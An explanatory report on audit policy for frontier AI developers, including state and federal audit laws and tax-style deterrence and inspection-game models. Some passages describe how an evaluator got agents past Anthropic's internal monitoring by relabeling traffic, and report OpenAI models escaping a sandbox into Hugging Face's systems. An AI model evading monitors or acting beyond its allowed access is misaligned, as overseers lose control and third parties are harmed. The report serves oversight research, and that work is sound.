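# Do unpredictable audits deter unsafe practice at frontier AI developers?

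## What is an unpredictable audit, and what audits do frontier AI developers face?

An AI audit is an independent check on how a company builds, tests and controls its AI systems. The companies that train the most capable models have mostly assessed their own safety work, with some help from outside testers they invited. That began to change in 2026, when Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of these companies, members of Congress introduced a bill to require them nationally, and outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

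An audit can find faults, which the company then repairs. A company that expects an audit, and would lose by failing it, also has a reason to fix faults beforehand. Tax authorities rely on this deterrent effect, and inspectors in some other fields arrive unannounced so that nobody can prepare for the visit. Whether unpredictable audits would make AI developers safer is an open question, because no field study has yet measured the deterrent effect of any audit on an AI developer. The main evidence comes from economic theory and the record of other industries.

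### The basic terms

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

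*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a third party uses non-public information both to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, if a developer states that automated monitors watch every AI agent its engineers use, a reader of the company's website can only take that on trust, but an auditor can ask for the monitoring records and work out how much agent traffic the monitors missed.

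An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests a model's abilities or behaviour, for example whether the model will give a novice usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Evaluations can form part of an audit but cannot replace one, because a model may pass every test while its developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy) with one shared password.

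*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedded assessment as one in which outside evaluators get roughly the access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The paper contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which evaluators send prompts to a model through an external interface and never see how the company uses the model internally. Some embedded assessments are not audits in the full sense. The first, at Anthropic, was closer to a staged attack than to a check against a written standard.

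Safety effort is any money or staff time a developer uses, or any delay it accepts, to reduce the risk from its systems. Examples include delaying a release for two weeks so that engineers can repair a faulty monitor, and paying for the computing power that runs the monitor.

Deterrence, the link between audits and safety effort, can be general or specific. General deterrence is the effect of possible audits on everyone who might face one, as when several developers repair their monitors because any of them could be audited. Specific deterrence is the effect of a past audit on the company that went through it, as when a developer whose monitors failed last year keeps them in better order this year. Among millions of taxpayers, researchers can separate the two effects by comparing people who have been audited with people who have not. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and under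 a yearly audit each will soon have been audited and be expecting another, so the two effects will be hard to tell apart.

### Four things that can be unpredictable

An audit is unpredictable to the extent that the audited party cannot foresee it, and the party might fail to foresee any of four separate things.

The audited organization may not know whether an audit will come at all, as is true for most taxpayers in any given year. Or it may know that an audit is coming but not when. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of this for AI companies, in which the developer would know that a spot check could fall within an agreed period but not on which day. They point out that inspectors of nuclear material, food and drug factories, and British restaurant kitchens already make unannounced visits.

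The third unknown is *what* the auditor will examine. A developer might know that auditors will arrive on 1 March but not which model, team or month of agent logs they will pick. The fourth is *how* they will examine it. An auditor interested in a company's monitoring system could read the documentation, interview the engineers, sample the logs or try to slip a misbehaving agent past the monitors. A company that expects a documentation review will polish its documents, which would help it little if the auditor tested the monitors instead.

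These four can vary independently, but much of the argument about "surprise audits" mistakenly treats them as one. A law could make the first predictable by guaranteeing one audit per calendar year, yet leave the other three unpredictable by letting the auditor choose the week, draw the systems by lot and keep the test methods confidential. A regulator could instead pick companies by lottery, then send the chosen ones six weeks' notice and a published checklist, so that only the selection would be a surprise.

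Unpredictable also doesn't mean quite the same thing as random. Some proposals tie audits to events, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities. Outsiders cannot forecast the date of such an audit, but the developer often can, because many of the triggers are visible only from inside the company, as Charnock and colleagues note, and the evaluator learns of them when the developer reports them.

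Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they mostly do so under custom contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what gets published. An audit on those terms is mostly predictable to the developer on all four counts.

### Audits in law and in bills

Two texts set out audit requirements for frontier developers: Illinois's SB 315 and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The audit provisions of both do not mention random selection or unannounced visits, or set a notice period. The closest provision to a surprise audit is a power in the federal bill to order an extra assessment at any time.

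| Law or bill | Who audits | How often | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Third party that the developer hires | Yearly | No rule |
| California SB 53 (enacted 2025) | No independent audit duty | None | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted 2026) | Rules for auditors, no duty to hire one | None | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, or experts it appoints | When the Commission sees grounds | Request with a stated purpose and deadline |
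| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Third party that the developer hires | Yearly | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Licensed organisation that the developer hires | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | No rule; access "upon request" |
| California Assure Act (bill) | Outside auditors placed in the company | Unclear | Unclear |

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed similar laws on transparency and incident reporting, but neither requires a yearly audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that skips the audit risks a civil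 fine.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it identifies and handles catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The section also forbids materially false statements about those risks. Because the developer writes its own framework, the audit largely tests whether the company did what it said it would do. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore be found compliant.

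The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The report covers any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

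None of this stops an auditor from choosing an unexpected week or an unexpected set of logs. But the developer can set the dates in its contract with the auditor, and the statute gives the auditor no right to arrive uninvited. The law's long lead time makes the first audit even more predictable. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one, to find and deal with problems early. Such a trial could be a sign that deterrence is working more or less as intended well before the first auditor's visit, but it could also be a rehearsal for the required audit.

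A California Assembly bill analysis describes amendments to SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, that would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The enacted law has no such requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach California took instead, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

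Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry is due by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The two laws cover who may carry out audits, but any requirement to be audited must come from other laws. De Boer's headline for *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* likewise notes that they do not yet lead to the audit of a single model.

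The European Union's AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission two powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Act sets no yearly schedule for using these powers, so a provider cannot be sure whether or when the Commission will act. Once the Commission decides to act, however, the provider gets warning, because each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The EU's general rules on product surveillance let national authorities make unannounced on-site inspections, and the Act extends those rules to AI systems, meaning finished products, but Articles 91 and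 92, which cover the models themselves, do not provide for such inspections.

Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must also ensure that qualified independent external evaluators carry out model evaluations, according to the passage Charnock and colleagues quote. Under the definitions above, these evaluations need not include an audit of the company.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits of AI models. The bill was introduced in the House and referred to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this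 kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with their own frameworks. The wording of this requirement closely follows the Illinois law. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the framework, governance and safeguards are *adequate*, which is harder than checking compliance.

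The licensed organisation would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to issue a supplement. The bill would give it "timely access upon request" to materials, which is slightly narrower than the access "at any time" described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Having to request materials makes the audit less of a surprise, because the developer gets at least some warning of what the assessor wants to see.

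A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could also order an extra assessment from a very large developer at any time, outside the normal cycle, for any of three purposes: to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has carried out recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for instance after a serious incident. The first purpose is broad enough that the official could apparently re-check a favourable report a month after its publication, on a date the developer could not have known in advance. But the power is discretionary, and the bill does not require anyone to use it at random. It also does not specify how long a developer would have between the order and the start of work.

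The bill might also displace the Illinois audit if Congress passed it. Trahan's office says one clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party auditing of frontier developers, and it lists SB 315 among the statutes the clause targets.

The newest proposal is California's Assure Act, which surfaced on 7 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes a bill that would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. Early coverage does not make clear how much the auditors could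 look at without asking first, which will depend on the access rights in the bill.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators were drafting laws, two developers voluntarily let evaluators in. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The evaluator found that the system monitored only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that changing a single setting removed the label, so the agent was no longer monitored. A separate bug left "subagents", the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored. METR judged that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed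 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The second assessment followed an accident in which OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI. They stayed for six days instead of the planned two and worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries with AI tools that cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

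Both developers agreed to the visits. Anthropic's was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned, and OpenAI's was a response to an incident that was already known. The visits provide little evidence about deterrence, since before March no developer had reason to expect one. They show that an outsider with inside access can find serious faults within weeks. A developer that doubted this would have had little reason to fear an audit, whether or not it was announced.

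Both companies' chief executives have since promised more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks in its offices and company laptops. His proposed terms would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive or confidential material from the team's reports, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues compare this kind of continuous presence to the resident inspectors whom US regulators keep at nuclear plants and inside the largest banks.

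These commitments are voluntary, and ongoing access differs from a spot check. It would change which of the four unknowns matters. If evaluators were based in the developer's offices, there would be no arrival to announce, and the developer would have less opportunity to prepare for a particular day. But it might not be able to foresee which log or system they would open next.

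## How does the chance of an audit change what a company does?

A developer that expects evaluators to read its logs can fix the problems they might find, or leave them and hope the evaluators miss them. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the 1960s, mostly for crime and tax. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for possible punishment, exceeds what they could gain by spending the same time and money on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as violent crime. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

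A higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment both reduce offending. Which matters more depends on how people feel about risk. Suppose a government halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine. The average fine per offence, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine, stays the same. The change strengthens deterrence for people who dislike risk, weakens it for people who enjoy risk, and leaves it unchanged for "risk-neutral" people, who care only about the average. This comparison alone does not settle whether a regulator should audit rarely and fine heavily.

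### The tax evasion model

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer has an income *y*, which the tax authority cannot see without an audit, and chooses an amount *x* to declare. Declared income is taxed at a rate *t*. With probability *p*, the authority audits the taxpayer and discovers the full income. The taxpayer then pays a penalty rate *r* on each undeclared dollar. This rate includes the tax owed, so it is higher than *t*.

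The taxpayer ends the year with one of two amounts:

- without an audit, *y* − *tx*
- with an audit, *y* − *tx* − *r*(*y* − *x*)

The model assumes that the taxpayer picks *x* to maximise expected utility:

(1 − *p*) × *U*(amount without an audit) + *p* × *U*(amount with an audit)

Utility, *U*, measures how much a sum of money is worth to its owner. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so losing $1,000 lowers utility by more than gaining $1,000 raises it.

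Now take an honest taxpayer who considers hiding a single dollar. If no audit comes, the taxpayer gains *t*. If one comes, the taxpayer loses *r* − *t*. An honest taxpayer has the same amount of money whether or not an audit happens, so at this starting point a dollar is worth the same in both cases and utility cancels out. Hiding the dollar pays if

(1 − *p*) × *t* > *p* × (*r* − *t*), which simplifies to *p* × *r* < *t*.

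Hiding an additional dollar of income therefore pays whenever the expected penalty rate is below the tax rate. With a tax rate of 30%, a penalty rate of 45% and a 2% chance of an audit, hiding $1,000 saves $300 in tax at an expected cost of $9. The chance of an audit would have to exceed two-thirds for honest reporting to cost less.

Risk aversion limits how much the taxpayer hides. The more the taxpayer hides, the poorer an audit would leave them, and the more each further dollar of penalty would hurt. Beyond some amount, the extra risk outweighs the extra saving. Raising *p* or *r* lowers that amount, so the taxpayer hides less.

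Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1999), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, point out that a risk-neutral taxpayer would hide either everything or nothing, depending on whether evasion has a positive expected payoff. They add that this result changes if the chance of detection grows with the amount hidden, as it probably does in most tax systems. Even a risk-neutral taxpayer may then hide some but not all.

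Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected one feature of the model in 1974. Allingham and Sandmo had based the penalty on hidden *income*, whereas many countries base it on the *tax* evaded. The penalty rate is then a multiple of the tax rate, *r* = *m* × *t*, and the condition for under-reporting becomes *p* × *m* × *t* < *t*, or simply

*p* × *m* < 1.

A higher tax rate raises the reward for successful evasion and the penalty in the same proportion, so these two effects cancel. The higher rate still leaves the taxpayer poorer, and if people take fewer risks as they become poorer, they will hide less income when taxes rise. In the original model, a higher rate could increase or reduce evasion. *Tax Evasion and Tax Rates* (Balassone and Jones, 1998) notes that Yitzhaki's answer attracted heavy criticism. His result holds because a penalty tied to the gain from cheating rises with that gain, and this reason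 matters more here than the result about tax rates.

The model also predicts far more cheating than occurs. Slemrod and Yitzhaki give a US audit rate of about 1.5% and a civil penalty of about 20% on top of the tax. *m* is therefore 1.2 and *p* × *m* is 0.018, so the expected cost of evading a dollar of tax is less than two cents. Most people nevertheless pay most of what they owe, so the audit rate and the statutory penalty cannot fully explain why people comply.

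### From tax returns to safety measures

For an AI developer, the counterpart of evaded tax is the cost of a safety measure it skips. Suppose the measure is a monitoring system that covers all of the company's internal AI agents, and that it costs *c*. A developer without it faces a chance *p* that auditors examine its monitoring, a chance *d* that they then notice the gap, and a sanction *S* if they do. The sanction includes every loss that follows from the finding, such as a fine, cancelled contracts or a delayed release. A risk-neutral developer that gains nothing else from the measure will take it if

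*p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *c*.

If the monitoring costs $10 million, *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.6, the developer has a 15% chance of being caught. Dividing $10 million by 0.15 gives about $67 million, and the sanction has to be at least that large. The answer is sensitive to each number:

| Case | *c* | *p* | *d* | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10 million | 0.25 | 0.6 | $67 million |
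| Rarer audits | $10 million | 0.10 | 0.6 | $167 million |
| Certain audit | $10 million | 1.00 | 0.6 | $17 million |
| Superficial audit | $10 million | 0.25 | 0.2 | $200 million |
| Thorough audit | $10 million | 0.25 | 0.9 | $44 million |
| Costlier measure | $50 million | 0.25 | 0.6 | $333 million |

The last row shows why Yitzhaki's correction matters outside tax. If the law sets one fixed fine for every shortfall, the developer will take the cheap measures and skip the expensive ones. If the fine is instead a multiple of what the developer saved, the cost of the measure cancels out, as the tax rate did. With the starting values of *p* and *d*, a multiple of about 6.7 would be enough for a measure of any price. But a regulator would need to establish what the developer had saved, which is harder than establishing an unpaid tax bill.

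The figures also assume that the cost and the risk of being caught cover the same period, but some measures are paid for once and last for years. Suppose the $10 million buys a monitor that lasts three years, and a developer that goes without it has an independent 15% chance of being caught each year. Its chance of being caught at least once is then about 39%, and a sanction of about $26 million would be enough, ignoring interest.

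Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the same kind of rule to Indian data protection law in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A violation could cost it 2.5 billion rupees in fines, the legal maximum, and another billion in lost reputation. If the chance of incurring these losses is 15%, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. The company would comply at any probability above roughly 3%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

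That 15% combines the chance that a data breach happens with the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, so the company pays only after something has gone wrong. An audit can impose a cost before any accident. This difference matters most for rare disasters. If a missing safeguard leads to a catastrophe once in a thousand years, a penalty imposed only after the catastrophe adds almost nothing to this year's expected costs, while an auditor could find the gap next month.

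### More audits or better ones

In the condition *p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *c*, doubling the chance of an audit has the same effect as doubling the chance that an audit finds the problem, but the two may not cost the same. Rablen (2014), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, models a tax authority with a fixed budget, which can pay for many quick audits or a few careful ones. Spending more labour on an audit uncovers a larger share of the hidden income, but each extra hour finds less than the one before.

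On that assumption, splitting one long audit into two short ones raises the total the authority can expect to find. A risk-neutral taxpayer would therefore fear many short audits more than a few long ones. A risk-averse taxpayer may instead fear a thorough audit more, because it uncovers more and leads to a bigger bill. Rablen finds that an authority trying to maximise its revenue, including fines, carries out so many audits that one more would reduce the income people voluntarily declare.

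This result depends partly on the assumption that an audit can find just a fraction of the hidden income. If an audit finds either everything or nothing, as the *d* in the safety condition implies, a taxpayer who combines the probabilities correctly cares only about the overall chance of being caught. Better audits then have the same effect as more frequent ones.

The assumption that an audit's first hours are the most productive is doubtful for AI developers. METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems to spot some of the weaknesses it found there. If an auditor needs the first week to learn how the systems fit together, a one-week audit will find little. Replacing one three-week audit with three one-week audits would then lower the chance of catching a serious gap. Short visits make more sense once the auditor knows the company.

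How much of the company an audit covers also matters. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of finding a particular faulty control is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. After three such audits it is about 69%, provided the company leaves the fault in place and each audit draws a fresh sample. So even a company certain to be audited once in a given year could have about a two-in-three chance that a particular fault would go undetected that year.

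### When safety effort is a matter of degree

Many safety decisions are about how much to do. A developer can test a model for two days or two months, and can have staff review 1% or 20% of the alerts from its monitors. Let *e* be the money it spends on safety effort and *A*(*e*) the accident losses it expects to bear itself, which fall as effort rises. The chance that an audit finds a shortfall, *d*(*e*), also falls. The developer chooses *e* to make this total as small as possible:

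*e* + *A*(*e*) + *p* × *d*(*e*) × *S*

The developer keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in accident losses and expected penalties combined. The penalty therefore encourages effort only to the extent that effort lowers *d*, the chance that auditors criticise the developer. If they would criticise it equally often whatever it did, even a very large penalty would not make it try harder.

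Companies have some reason to spend on safety even without audits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Accidents such as toxic output or bad advice cost those businesses money, and safety training makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns. The supplier may still spend less than is best for the industry as a whole, because the fees it negotiates with its customers do not reflect the full value of a safer model. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, but assumes that audits with large enough fines could enforce it.

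This example uses invented numbers to show how large the shortfall might be. Suppose a developer that spends *e* million dollars on safety expects to lose 400/*e* million dollars from accidents. Without audits it would spend $20 million, because each further dollar would save it less than a dollar. Suppose accidents are also expected to cost outsiders 2,100/*e* million dollars. The total of safety spending and everyone's expected losses is lowest when the developer spends $50 million. At that level, an extra dollar saves outsiders 84 cents and the developer only 16.

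To make the developer spend $50 million, the expected penalty must fall by 84 cents for each extra dollar it spends. If *p* is 0.25, and each extra million dollars lowers the chance of a bad finding by one percentage point, the sanction must be $336 million. The calculation requires a reasonable estimate of the harm to outsiders, which nobody has for catastrophic accidents. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

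### How far the comparison with tax holds

An auditor can try to reconstruct a taxpayer's true income and compare it with the tax return. Some of a developer's statements can be checked in a similar way, such as a claim that it monitors all its internal agents, and the tax model applies to these fairly directly. However, a developer that writes its own safety framework can choose to promise less, whereas taxpayers cannot choose their own tax rate. If auditors check only whether the developer kept its promises, a higher expected penalty gives it a reason to make vaguer ones.

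Safety effort is harder to check. Economists call it a hidden action, meaning that the auditor sees only signs of how hard the company tried. Those signs can mislead, because whether a team misses a dangerous flaw depends on luck as well as care.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained AI model. Privacy laws can require a company to delete a person's data, but a model that has already learned from the data may retain its influence. Unlearning tends to make the model perform worse, so the company has a reason not to do it thoroughly. In the paper, the auditor cannot observe how thoroughly the company did it, and instead runs statistical tests and treats a single failed test as proof of a violation. The auditor is more likely to detect incomplete unlearning when it runs more tests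 or when the unlearning was less thorough.

Tests that can err may also fail a company that did everything right. Five independent tests with a 2% false-alarm rate each would wrongly fail a compliant company almost 10% of the time. This weakens deterrence, because effort no longer buys safety from punishment. If *w* is the chance that an audit wrongly faults a developer that took the measure, the condition becomes

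*p* × (*d* − *w*) × *S* ≥ *c*.

In the starting example, a *w* of 0.1 raises the required sanction from $67 million to $80 million. If *w* were as high as *d*, no sanction would work. The basic result still holds when effort is hidden, but only to the extent that auditors can tell good work from bad. The developer will also favour the measures that auditors can see. Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe a risk-neutral taxpayer who declares all wages, which employers report to the tax authority, and hides all income from odd jobs. A developer could likewise keep excellent records and neglect a hard-to-test safeguard that matters more.

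The small number of frontier developers also makes *p* harder to estimate. A tax authority that audits 2% of several million people can publish that rate, and taxpayers can treat it as fixed. With five or six developers, *p* is largely each company's guess about what one auditor will do. The auditor and the company may also adapt to each other, which makes a fixed *p* less realistic. If the law requires a yearly audit of every large developer, as Illinois will from 2028, the chance of *some* audit is close to one, so the useful *p* is the chance that auditors examine a particular practice. The condition still works with that reading, with the auditor's choice of what to examine replacing the tax authority's choice of whom to audit.

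With few developers, risks also don't average out as they do across many taxpayers. Slemrod and Yitzhaki observe that the risks individual taxpayers take are independent, so they create no risk for society as a whole. Thousands of people may get away with evasion while the government still collects roughly the revenue it expected. But if one of five developers gets away with a dangerous shortcut, the other four's good conduct does not reduce the danger from that shortcut. An audit policy could therefore fail for AI developers even if it produced the high average compliance that would make it a success in tax.

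Tax evasion also harms other people, who have to make up the missing revenue. But the harm is roughly the unpaid sum, and a taxpayer who is caught can repay it with a penalty. An AI accident could cost outsiders many times what the developer saved, and possibly more than the developer is worth. No payment would undo deaths. The condition *p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *c* still describes what a self-interested developer would do, because it depends only on the developer's own costs, but it doesn't show whether the measure is worth taking. Tax law fixes the amount owed before the auditor starts work, whereas in AI safety someone first has to decide how much effort the developer owes.

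## Does an auditor gain by choosing at random?

The condition *p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *c* treats the chance of an audit as a fixed number. In practice an auditor decides how often to audit, and each audit takes time and money. An auditor that expects to find nothing would rather not audit, and a developer that realises this has little to fear. Game theorists study this problem with "inspection games". *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists tax, arms control and fare evasion among their uses.

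### One developer and one auditor

In the simplest model, the developer either takes a safety measure at a cost *c* or skips it, which economists call shirking. The auditor cannot see which the developer has done unless it audits, at a cost *k*. An audit always exposes a shirker, who then loses *S*. The auditor gains *B* from exposing one, perhaps as a share of the fine or a better reputation.

Let *c* = 10, *S* = 100, *k* = 1 and *B* = 20, all in millions of dollars. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and the auditor's second.

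| | Auditor audits | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the measure | −10, −1 | −10, 0 |
| Developer shirks | −100, 19 | 0, 0 |

Both sides have to be unpredictable, because no fixed pair of choices can last. If the auditor always audits, the developer takes the measure and every audit wastes $1 million. If the auditor then stops auditing, the developer skips the measure, and a $1 million audit would bring in $20 million.

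The developer is indifferent between taking the measure and shirking when the expected loss from shirking equals the cost of the measure, *p* × *S* = *c*. This gives an audit probability of *c*/*S*, or 10%. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected reward from an audit equals its cost, *q* × *B* = *k*, where *q* is the chance that the developer shirks. This gives a *q* of *k*/*B*, or 5%. At these rates neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

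If an audit catches a shirker only with probability *d*, the auditor audits at a rate of *c*/(*d* × *S*) and the developer shirks at a rate of *k*/(*d* × *B*). When *d* is 0.6, these rates are about 17% and 8%.

All of this applies even if the developer doesn't choose at random. The 5% could be the share of its many safety decisions on which it cuts corners, or the probability the auditor assigns to corner-cutting by a company that has already decided whether to do it.

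The auditor gains nothing from randomising itself, because at a 5% shirking rate an audit brings in exactly what it costs. Random choice only stops the developer from learning a pattern and shirking when it expects no audit.

### The paradox of penalties

In this equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose a legislature doubles the sanction to $200 million. A 5% chance of an audit is now enough to make the developer indifferent between complying and shirking, so the auditor halves its audits. The developer still shirks 5% of the time because the auditor's payoffs haven't changed.

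| Case | Audit rate | Rate of shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 5% |
| Sanction doubled to $200 million | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of the measure doubled to $20 million | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of an audit halved to $0.5 million | 10% | 2.5% |
| Reward for catching a shirker doubled to $40 million | 10% | 2.5% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the result in the second row as the title of a paper, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990). A follow-up, *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), reached the same conclusion in two more complicated games between police and public. At equilibrium, changing the penalties changes what the police do but not the amount of crime.

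*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to training AI models. One model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. At equilibrium, the rate of bad answers depends only on the checking model's rewards, and stronger penalties for bad answers weaken the checking model's incentive to check.

Their version also includes a cost to the checker, *f*, for each false alarm, which raises the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour to (*k* + *f*)/(*B* + *f*). Suppose that investigating a compliant developer costs the auditor an extra $5 million in lost goodwill. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would shirk 24% of the time instead of 5%. This could matter under Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, because the developer hires the auditor and could replace it.

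The paradox disappears if *B* rises with *S*. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a tax authority that keeps the fines it collects and tries to maximise revenue after audit costs. A larger fine makes audits more profitable and evasion riskier, and at the new equilibrium there are fewer audits and less evasion. If the auditor in the example collected the whole sanction, so that *B* equalled *S*, the developer would shirk 1% of the time. Doubling the sanction would then cut shirking to 0.5% and audits from 10% to 5%.

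Others have also disputed the paradox. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a CESifo working paper on tax evasion, calls it misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the game using payoffs from empirical studies of crime and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after all.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) points to the same conclusion, since fines reduced non-compliance among participants in its laboratory experiment. But standard theory already predicted this for the game used, so the experiment does not refute Tsebelis.

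The paradox also depends on the auditor adjusting to the change in penalties. If an agency fixes its audit plan a year ahead, a heavier sanction deters for at least that year. Whether AI auditors would ease off when penalties rise depends largely on who pays them and what they gain from a finding. A private auditor whose fee cannot depend on the result, as in Illinois, gets no direct share of a larger fine.

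### An auditor that binds itself

Now suppose the auditor can commit, meaning it can bind itself in advance to an audit rule. It announces an 11% chance of an audit, just above *c*/*S*. Shirking would cost the developer $11 million on average and save it $10 million, so the developer always takes the measure.

Commitment takes little extra auditing. Without it, the auditor spends an average of $100,000 per period and the developer shirks 5% of the time. With commitment, the auditor spends $110,000 and the developer stops shirking. If each act of shirking did $500 million of expected harm to the public, the extra $10,000 would prevent an average of $25 million of harm per period.

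But the auditor then has no reason of its own to pay for the audits. Each one costs $1 million and finds nothing, so the auditor would save money by quietly skipping a few. After several years of clean reports, a budget office might well suggest the same. Once the developer notices that audits are being skipped, the threat of one no longer deters it from unsafe practice.

Graetz and colleagues call such an announcement an "empty threat" and leave it out of their model, in which taxpayers file first and the authority then decides whom to audit based on what it expects to earn. When audits cost more, evasion rises until the average audit finds enough to cover the higher cost. The chance that the authority audits a given low-income return stays the same, but more people report low incomes, so the total number of audits rises.

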